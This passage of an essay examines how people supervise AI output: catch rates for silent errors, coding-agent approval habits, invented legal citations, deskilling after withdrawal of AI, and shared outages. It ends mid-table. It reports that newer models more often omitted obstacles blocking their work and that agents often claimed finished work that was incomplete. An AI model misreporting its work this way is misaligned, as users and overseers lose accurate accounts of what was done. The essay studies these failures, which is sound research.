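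The remaining difference is speed. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI was spreading unusually fast. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so little that it accounted for 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption in tasks where errors have serious consequences, but said that such adoption could leave regulators unable to act in time. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), the historian of technology Lee Vinsel still finds the way people are adopting AI entirely ordinary.

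But those 2024 figures are now a poor guide. In the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code more than doubled within months during 2026. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) conclude that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functions of American critical infrastructure, and that safeguards are not keeping up. If they are right, the condition Narayanan and Kapoor set for their optimism no longer holds in some of the places where it matters most.

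A calculation shows why speed matters. Suppose the share of work that depends on a technology grows by 2 percentage points a year, the first serious failure comes after ten years, and binding rules take four more years, as they did after 2003. Now suppose dependence grows four times as fast. More use should bring the first failure sooner, so we assume the chance of failure at any time is proportional to the amount of work that depends on the technology.

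| Growth in dependence per year | First serious failure | Dependence at that point | Dependence when rules take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | After 10 years | 20% | 28% |
| 8 points | After 5 years | 40% | 72% |

With faster growth, society is twice as dependent when the failure occurs, and most of the further gap develops while legislators are still writing the rules. If they needed one year instead of four, dependence in the second case would be 48 per cent when the rules took effect.

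The calculation leaves out one advantage of rapid adoption. When a technology spreads within five years, most of the people who knew the old way of working are still in their jobs. Electrification took so long that many of the people who had run American factories on steam had retired by the time those factories fully depended on electricity.

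## How long failures keep people careful, and which errors they miss

After a blackout, engineers strengthen the lines, and growing demand takes years to use up the new capacity. A person's caution after an AI failure may fade much faster. Under the belief rule in the earlier examples, a failure loses half its influence on perceived risk in about seven periods, but that number was a guess. An experiment from October 2026 gives a first rough idea of the real rate and of what people overlook while they think they are being careful.

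### Planted errors in a programming task

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks the agent produced correct code. In two others its code failed the automatic tests, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two the code passed the tests but contained a silent error. For example, one program that totalled members' charges ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They did one task of each kind, saw how their solutions had done, and then did another of each kind in the same order.

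Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39 per cent. They caught 12 of the 24 that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of the 11 that were separated from the failure by one correct task.

Taken at face value, this result means that a single success undid the effect of the failure. In the belief rule, that would require a learning rate far above 0.1. Even at 0.5, a user who noticed a failure every five periods would put the risk at 52 per cent just after one failure and 3 per cent just before the next. The user's estimate would still average 20 per cent, but they would be cautious mostly on the one or two tasks after each failure.

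These numbers are very small, though. The 11 tasks came from six people, and two more catches would have tripled their score. The tasks also varied widely in difficulty. Participants caught 75 per cent of the refund errors, but only 8 per cent of the errors in a program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for each task's average catch rate, but they had only 11 or 12 attempts per task to estimate that rate from. They call the result suggestive, and it fits their earlier expectation that the effect would be strongest on the very next task.

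The 9 per cent rate is also lower than would be expected if caution simply wore off. Participants who met the silent error before that round's visible failure caught it 39 per cent of the time, so those who had a correct task between the failure and the silent error should have fallen back to about that level. Perhaps seeing the agent recover from a failure is more reassuring than never seeing it fail. It is at least as likely that these six participants were unlucky or less skilled, since beginners in the study caught 17 per cent of silent errors and advanced programmers 57 per cent.

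Overall, a visible failure made no detectable difference to the catch rate, which the paper gives as 40 per cent afterwards and 39 per cent before. (The counts for the two groups add up to 13 of 35, which is 37 per cent, not 40, so one result seems to be missing.) The comparison is imperfect because everyone had already seen the agent fail by the second round. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that visible failures keep people alert to silent ones.

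Learning about their own misses seems to have helped participants more. They caught 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round (28 per cent) and 18 of 35 in the second (51 per cent), after they had seen their results. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks but failed one, said this made them suspect a trap. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Programmers also don't get a list of the errors they have just missed at work.

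### Checking the wrong thing

Participants missed errors even though they usually did some checking of their own. In 65 of the 71 cases they made a check beyond the compulsory tests, and they did so equally often in both rounds. But in 23 cases the check was general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. A general check will seldom reveal that a program ignores refunds. Entering a charge and then an equal refund would expose this error immediately, because the balance should be zero.

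Participants tested something specific to the task in 40 cases, and in 35 of those the test produced evidence of the error. In five of those 35 cases, the participant looked at the evidence but did not see what it meant. In the second round, participants checked no more often than before, but they aimed their checks better and understood the results better.

Participants also did not know when they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 (79 per cent) of the 43 silent errors they failed to fix. Average confidence on these tasks fell only slightly after they saw their first-round results, from 4.17 to 4.09. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 on the others, although some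 of the extra time must have gone into fixing it.

An organisation that asks its staff whether they still check the AI's work will therefore learn little about how many errors they catch. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) found a similar weakness in the research. Nearly all the studies it reviewed recorded whether people relied on a wrong answer, but few measured whether they had doubted it or tried to check it.

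### Steady machines and rare targets

Older experiments used more people or many more trials, although none involved modern AI. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. The system's reliability stayed at a constant high or low level for some participants and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the others.

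After about 20 minutes, people using the system with constant reliability caught roughly a third of the faults it missed, while people using the system with varying reliability caught about four-fifths. But when participants only had to watch the gauges, they caught nearly all the faults, whether reliability varied or not.

This gives some support to critics who say erratic AI keeps its users alert, but it also suggests that the protection would weaken if AI became consistently good, or even consistently mediocre. The experiment's second result is less reassuring, because people hand work to an AI mostly so they can do something else in the meantime. The simulator's faults were also plain to anyone who looked at the right gauge, unlike a missing refund.

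Rare errors are harder to catch, even for someone looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one picture in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

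The *number* of missed tools still fell, since those percentages come to 35 misses per 1,000 pictures when tools are common, 16 when they are less common and 3 when they are rare. An AI that makes fewer errors could likewise leave fewer uncaught, even though its users catch a smaller share.

People missed some of the tools because they pressed the wrong key. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back their last answer, and most of the extra misses that occur when targets are rare disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) still found frequent misses for some types of rare targets in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*, so hasty answers do not explain all the misses.

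Wolfe, Horowitz, Van Wert and colleagues (2007) also looked for a remedy, in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*. Several attempts failed. The one that worked interrupted the search with short bursts in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. People then kept catching rare targets for a while without feedback. This fits the programming study, in which participants improved after seeing their results. In both cases, people became better at catching errors after somebody who knew the answers showed them what they were missing.

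### How programmers supervise their agents

Outside the laboratory, people decide for themselves how closely to watch. Claude Code asks by default for permission before each action, but users can let it go ahead without asking. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. Users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience, in about 9 per cent of turns instead of 5. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one prompt.)

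Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently, watching the work and stepping in when necessary instead of approving each step. That is plausible, since new users can stop an action they dislike by refusing permission and so have less need to interrupt. But interruptions are an imperfect sign of vigilance. Only 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also points out that experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more human input.

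The agent also does more between prompts when the user knows the subject well. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), each prompt set off about 12 actions in experts' sessions and 5 in novices'. If the users with long experience were also the experts, which is only partly true, they would have interrupted slightly less often than newer users, about 0.75 times per 100 actions instead of 1. In any case, a silent error gives users no reason to interrupt, because nothing looks wrong while the agent is working.

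Programmers' own accounts are less reassuring. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. About as many said it was hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 69 per cent thought line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents write.

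Developers' care in reviewing an agent's code did not carry over to its actions. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often let through at least one type of action, such as running a risky command or reading a file of passwords, without a close look. The figure was 67 per cent among the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. An agent's action can delete data or expose a secret without leaving any trace in the code the developer later reviews.

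Developers who knew about failures were not more cautious either. Among those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported no such awareness. Heavy users probably hear of more problems and also approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey is evidence against the simple view that people who know agents go wrong will watch them more closely. It doesn't establish that hearing about failures makes people careless, because the answers are self-reported, the sample is not representative, and some approvals without close review are reasonable.

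### Obstacles that an agent does not report

How many failures users can see also depends on what the agent reports. Suppose an agent has to total twelve monthly sales files and cannot find the one for June. If it reports that the file is missing, the user can see the failure and look for the file, but if it totals the other eleven and reports that the job is done, the failure is silent.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

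Two tests are too few to establish a trend, and the effect of the instructions suggests that developers can do a good deal about the problem. But the finding contradicts the assumption that a better model must also be easier to supervise. Users meet the same problem in practice. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 per cent of developers said that agents often claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken. The figure can reflect only the cases that developers noticed.

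### Invented citations in court

Lawyers provide a longer test, because newspapers around the world covered one of their early failures. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm over a submission that cited at least six court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers had produced what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Anyone can guard against the same mistake by looking up the cases cited.

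Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions that deal with invented material of this kind. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, counted the American entries involving a lawyer and found 4 from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to 12 October. The publicity did not stop lawyers from filing unchecked citations. But many more lawyers were using AI by 2026, so the share of them who did this might have fallen even as the number rose.

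The latest figures point to a fall in new cases. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases from all countries by late November. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth.

AI use was growing in the meantime. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer trainees used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year before. Most people in the database are representing themselves, and nobody knows how fast their use has grown. If use across all these groups rose by a tenth between the first and third quarters, cases per user fell by about 26 per cent, while the raw count fell by 19 per cent.

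Part of the fall may come from delays in record-keeping. The database held 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The current total includes 944 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin must have found well over a hundred of them some time after they were decided. The counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow too. Courts also take weeks or months to rule on a filing, so decisions from the summer of 2026 partly reflect how people worked in the spring.

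Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, not more careful users. If he is right, the decline isn't evidence that users have become more vigilant. An invented case is also one of the easiest errors to expose, since an opponent or a judge only has to search for it. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) lists misrepresented precedents and false quotations as other frequent types, and somebody has to read the decision to catch those. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database covers only what courts have dealt with, not every fake citation. We therefore cannot use it to determine how many subtler errors go undetected.

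### When it makes sense not to check

The main reply to this evidence is that people may check less because checking is no longer worth the effort. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes models in which people decide whether to rely on an AI by weighing how likely it is to be right, how likely they are to be right themselves, and what is at stake. One participant in the programming experiment said that the tasks had felt unimportant and that they would have checked more on a serious one. Laboratory results may therefore understate how careful people are on tasks that matter.

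The simplest version of the rule is to check when

probability of an error × loss from an error > cost of checking

Suppose an error would cost $1,000 and a check costs $20. If the AI is wrong 5 per cent of the time, skipping the check costs $50 on average, so checking saves money. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, skipping it costs only $5 on average, so continuing to check every output would waste money. The break-even point is 2 per cent. Participants in the Anthis experiment moved in the direction this rule implies when they bid more for a tool after seeing it make fewer errors.

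The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. If checks find only some errors, the expected saving shrinks in proportion. With the 39 per cent catch rate from the programming experiment, a $20 check at a 5 per cent error rate saves slightly less than it costs, on average. People who check badly may have little reason to check, and they would do better to learn where to look for errors.

The next table applies the rule to 1,000 outputs, with checks that catch 80 per cent of errors. The user pays for the checks and loses $1,000 for each error that gets through. In the last column, each of these errors is also assumed to cost somebody else $1,000.

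| AI's error rate | Does checking pay for the user? | Errors that get through | Cost to the user | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 10 | $30,000 | $40,000 |
| 3% | Yes | 6 | $26,000 | $32,000 |
| 2% | No | 20 | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| 0.5% | No | 5 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

Every improvement in the AI leaves the user better off, even if more errors get through. When the error rate falls from 3 to 2 per cent, the user sensibly stops checking, and the number of errors that get through more than triples, although no one has become complacent or misjudged anything. If the user bears the whole loss, this is not a problem, because the saving from not checking outweighs the loss from the extra errors.

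The reply fails when other people bear part of the loss. In the last column, the same improvement raises the total cost from $32,000 to $40,000, so here a better AI increases total harm, at least until its error rate falls much further. If the user had kept checking at the 2 per cent error rate, only four errors would have got through and the total cost would have been $28,000.

Invented citations harm people other than the lawyer who files them. The opposing side pays its lawyers to search for decisions that do not exist, the judge loses time, and the client may lose the case. When American courts ordered lawyers in the database to pay, the median amount was $3,000, by Vaquill AI's count. If checking a brief's citations takes $200 worth of time, a lawyer who considered only that payment would skip the check whenever the chance of being ordered to pay was below about 1 in 15. Lawyers also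 risk damage to their reputations, which is presumably one reason most of them do check.

The reply also fails when users misjudge the error rate. Someone who believes it is 0.5 per cent when it is 5 per cent saves $20 on each output but loses $50. Silent failures make this mistake easy. If users notice only one error in ten, even a careful count will give them 0.5 per cent. In the programming study, people who had just missed an error were highly confident, which suggests that such underestimates are common, though the study did not ask anyone to estimate the agent's error rate.

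Even users who were right to stop checking have also stopped collecting evidence. If the error rate later climbs from 0.5 to 5 per cent, perhaps because they have begun to give the AI a new kind of work, they will have no check results to show that they should start again. They could check one output in ten at random, which costs an average of $2 per output. Even with perfect checks, they would need about 200 outputs, on average, to catch the first error after the change, and by then about nine others would have got through. At $1,000 per error, that delay is expensive, but someone who never checks might not discover the change at all.

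Making checks cheaper would help more than warnings. In the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, general notices that an AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies, and in one study they caught more errors when they had a description of where the AI tends to fail. Explanations alone could make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. A source that someone can open in a minute lowers the cost of checking. If it cut that cost from $20 to $4, checking every output would be worth the money again, even at an error rate of 0.5 per cent.

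## What people can do when the AI is taken away

Users who have stopped checking an AI's work can start again at any time if they still know what good work looks like. But the comparison with debt implies that people who use AI gradually lose the ability to do the work themselves, and that nobody notices until the AI is gone. Testing this requires a comparison that separates lost ability from the loss of the tool, because people who lose a useful tool will get less done even if they are as capable as ever.

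Suppose an analyst wrote 10 reports a week before using AI and writes 15 with it. If the AI fails and the analyst goes back to writing 10, the analyst has lost no ability, although an employer who has staffed for 15 will still be short of reports. If the analyst manages only 8, some ability has been lost. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) uses a slightly stricter test, which is whether people do worse without the AI than they would have done if they had never had it. This test also counts any improvement they missed. Nobody can observe the same person both ways, and the paper calls rigorous measurement an open question.

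Poor results without AI can have four quite different causes.

| Problem | How to recognise it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Slower work | The person does the task as well as before they had AI, but not at the speed others now expect | More time or more staff |
| Lost skill | The person does worse than before they had AI | Practice |
| Skill never acquired | The person does worse than similar people who learned without AI | Teaching |
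| Unwillingness | The person could do the task but skips it or puts it off | A reason to do it |

### Four days without chatbots, four weeks without ChatGPT

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, who kept a diary while they went four working days without language models. In their diaries and interviews, they often described working slowly or being unwilling to do tasks. An English teacher took so much longer to find materials that she had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Others postponed tasks until the study was over, or accepted lower quality. Some had been avoiding asking other people for help because it felt like a burden on them, but when they did ask, they found those people more useful than the AI.

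Some of what participants said also suggested missing skill. All ten thought that language models had held back their skills, and a junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". An undergraduate said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. But Oh and colleagues did not test anyone's skills, and they decline to call the difficulties skill degradation. They think people had arranged their work around a tool they expected to have.

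In an older and larger case, Italy's data protection authority ordered a halt to ChatGPT's processing of Italians' data on 31 March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers' activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in the four days before and after the ban began. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, and less experienced programmers improved. In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi, Bana and colleagues followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months. They estimated that losing ChatGPT reduced Italian programmers' output by 6.4 per cent, measured by the projects they started and the code they saved or submitted.

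The two results are compatible, since a delay in a software project may take more than four days to show. Neither is evidence of a hidden loss. If ChatGPT had raised output by about 6 per cent, a fall of about that size would only return programmers to their earlier output. ChatGPT was four months old at the time and programmers were mostly copying code from a chat window, so the ban is a poor guide to what would happen now to people whose agents write nearly all their code.

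### People who were still learning

The best-known withdrawal experiment, published in *PNAS* in 2025, involved students learning new material. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues had about a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics over four 90-minute sessions. Some used an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints but not answers, and the rest had no AI. According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 per cent lower on a later test that everyone took unaided. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127 per cent more practice problems than those without AI, but their test scores were not detectably different.

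A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought the students without AI were learning least. The experiment supports the idea of a hidden deficit to that extent, but the students who used AI had failed to gain a skill rather than lost one they already had. In a review of such experiments, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) also cautions that the result for the hint-giving version suggests but does not establish that better design prevents the harm.

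Software engineers learning a new tool had a similar problem. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 engineers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it, and half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the whole solution. In a quiz straight afterwards, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need when an AI's code is wrong. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

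Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. The four engineers who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the better scorers may have been more interested to begin with.

Using AI can also leave people more capable once it is taken away. Contractor and Reyes, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), gave some students access to an AI assistant during a study session and then tested everyone without it. The students who had used the session with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, a difference equal to about a quarter of what students without AI learned in the session, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. They were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, but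 the gains were still 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations when rule-breakers were excluded. According to Fan, students who had asked for explanations gained most, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once it was gone. In another trial Fan describes, 968 people practised expressing empathy, received comments from an AI on their attempts, and improved by almost one standard deviation.

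Evidence from outside the classroom supports the same conclusion. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-reliant practice predicted smaller gains in skill among users who seemed to let AI replace their practice, but not among those who seemed to use it alongside their own work. Yao also matched these users to the entry lists of two international programming contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. The results are consistent with people who use AI to support their practice getting through the qualifying rounds, and those who use it as a substitute being screened out.

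### Giving up

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to distinguish being unable to do a task from being unwilling to do it. In their first trial, 354 American adults worked through 15 problems with fractions. For the first 12, some could use GPT-5, which had been given the solutions in advance. They then lost access without warning. They solved 57 per cent of the last three problems and skipped 20 per cent, while people who had never had the AI solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

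Part of that gap came from the method. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those who had passed the threshold with the AI's help. A second trial, with 667 people, used an unaided pretest instead, and the gap shrank. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the problems after losing access, against 77 per cent for the group that never had it. The AI group also skipped 10 per cent, against 7 per cent, but that difference could have been due to chance.

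Skipping would explain only about half the gap in each trial, even if people could have solved every extra problem they skipped. Wrong answers made up the rest. People are also more likely to skip a problem they find hard, so skipping isn't a pure measure of unwillingness, though Liu and colleagues treat it as one. Participants earned no more money for correct answers, and an employee with a deadline might try harder than they did.

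The people without AI probably did better because they had just practised on a dozen problems. It is unlikely that anyone forgot how to add fractions in the 10 to 15 minutes these trials lasted. In the second trial, participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints, although the two groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

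### Doctors who already had the skill

To find out whether AI causes people to lose a skill, researchers have to study people who already had it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined the work of 19 Polish doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In late 2021 their four clinics introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it in the three months after.

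The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below their rate before the AI was introduced. Either a few months of exposure to the AI harmed their performance more than the AI helped it, even while they were using it, or something else had changed. Poland did suspend its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take many more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, and the later patients may have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture.

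Other details make a general loss of skill less likely. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per procedure as before. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the 14 men's fell only from 25.2 to 22.4. The women therefore account for about two-thirds of the drop in detections, and an unusually high rate over three months may fall back by chance. The researchers also had no record of how long each inspection took. In their reply to critics, they described the study as hypothesis-generating.

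Among those critics, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggested that the doctors were reallocating their skill. A doctor who can rely on the AI to spot growths may practise spotting them less and concentrate on exposing the whole surface of the bowel. This does harm only when the AI is unavailable or wrong, so they recommended regular practice with it switched off.

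Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of patients before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. The change was not significant, but the margin of error would allow a fall to about 23 per cent. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. The gain from before AI to after it almost disappears when the analysis adjusts for which doctor did each procedure, because three doctors with lower detection rates did few procedures in the last phase.

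The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI completely. If so, the Polish doctors had probably got into the habit of waiting for the AI's prompts, rather than forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

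*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a single centre where half the rooms had AI. The team included developers of the AI, as the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out, and doctors can improve for many reasons in three years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

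### How fast ability returns, and whether losses compound

Meng's model assumes that cognitive debt, like an unpaid loan, grows even without further use of AI. At 10 per cent a period, a debt is 2.6 times its original size after 10 periods and 6.7 times after 20. Ordinary forgetting, by contrast, slows down. Someone who starts with a skill of 100 and forgets a tenth of what remains each period loses 10 points in the first period, about 4 in the tenth and about 1 in the twentieth, and can never lose more than 100 in total.

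The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found something similar in the 1880s by memorising lists of nonsense syllables and later relearning them. After 20 minutes, relearning a list took him 58 per cent less time than learning it had. The saving was 34 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after a month. Most of the forgetting came early, and he still retained something after a month. Professional skills are very different from nonsense syllables, but if they fade in a similar way, the loss does not compound.

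*The enrichment paradox* (2026) argues that dependence on AI can become irreversible. Its estimates of the rate of forgetting, based on the Turkish, Polish and other studies, differ by a factor of about 25. Each comes from adjusting one number until the model matches one observed decline. This is always possible, and it cannot show whether losses speed up, slow down or reverse. The paper also treats the Turkish result as forgetting, although those students had never learned the material.

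Gaps left by skills that people never acquire are more likely to compound, because later learning builds on earlier learning. A student who doesn't understand fractions will get less out of algebra. Fan cites an experiment with 120 people in which those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. Fan also describes records of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and their results fell in supervised tests but rose in unsupervised ones. Neither study shows that one gap causes another.

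None of these researchers retrained people who had lost a skill and timed their recovery. American regulators let a lapsed reactor operator return after 40 supervised hours, which implies that they expect a qualified person to recover in about a working week. Someone who never qualified needs the full training from a person who still has the skill. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, says that lost skill can in principle be remedied simply by bringing back the practice that AI displaced.

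### Pilots and the autopilot

Airlines have faced this problem for longer than offices have. In 2016 the psychologists Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann reported an experiment in which 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, followed the correct path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

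Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator two years earlier and found that their skill at controlling the plane by hand was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If other work is similar, a lawyer who has relied on AI for years might still write a good clause but fail to notice that a contract needs one.

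Air France flight 447 is the usual example of what can follow. On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. The crew never recovered from the stall, although the speed readings were valid again within about a minute. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

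The accident fits Bainbridge's account of an operator who must suddenly take over a system that is already in trouble. But French investigators found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. They therefore failed at least partly because they had never learned the skill, and more routine manual flying at low altitude might not have prevented the accident. The stall warning also misled them, because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and started again when the crew correctly lowered the nose. Other crews had lost their speed readings in the same way and landed safely.

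Flying became far safer while this automation spread. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger's risk of being killed was about 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–1977 and 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, roughly a fortieth as high. Those figures include deaths in accidents where pilots mishandled the aircraft after the automation disengaged, so they already include any harm from fading skill. Better engines, weather forecasts and air traffic control explain some of the improvement. Still, the record is strong evidence that automation can weaken a human skill while total harm falls a great deal.

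However, airlines achieved this while maintaining the fallback. They typically test their pilots in simulators about every six months, on emergencies that most will never meet in the air. In 2013, after the 2009 crashes of Air France 447 and a plane that stalled near Buffalo, New York, the American regulator went further and required airline pilots to practise recovering from full stalls. It gave airlines until 2019 to comply, so closing that gap in training took ten years from the crashes, even in an industry that investigates every fatal crash.

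## Whether AI failures hit many users at once

Many AI users depend on the same few models and data centres, so a single fault can affect a large number of them at once. By contrast, a pilot who is out of practice at manual flying endangers only the aircraft they are flying.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of losing their AI on a given day. If the risks are independent, about ten firms lose it each day, give or take three, and more than 20 do so on fewer than two days in a thousand. If all 1,000 rely on one service, they all lose it on about one day in a hundred and none do on the other days. Both cases average ten failures a day, but the worst days are much worse when the firms share a service.

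The average harm can differ too, because help is limited. If 50 contractors can do the work by hand and the risks are independent, practically every firm in trouble finds one. With a shared fault, 950 firms find nobody on the day it occurs, which averages 9.5 unaided firms a day.

Shared risk also produces longer calm periods. When risks are independent, a failure hits some firm almost every day, and the others can hear about it. When all the firms share one service, there is an 82 per cent chance that 20 days will pass without a failure anywhere. Users who learn only from crises, like those in Meng's model, would have plenty of time to grow careless.

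### The morning of 3 September 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, failed on the same Thursday morning. The table gives Pacific times, which WIRED and Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) took from the companies' statements and status pages.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble over | The company's explanation |
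|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 | 9:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
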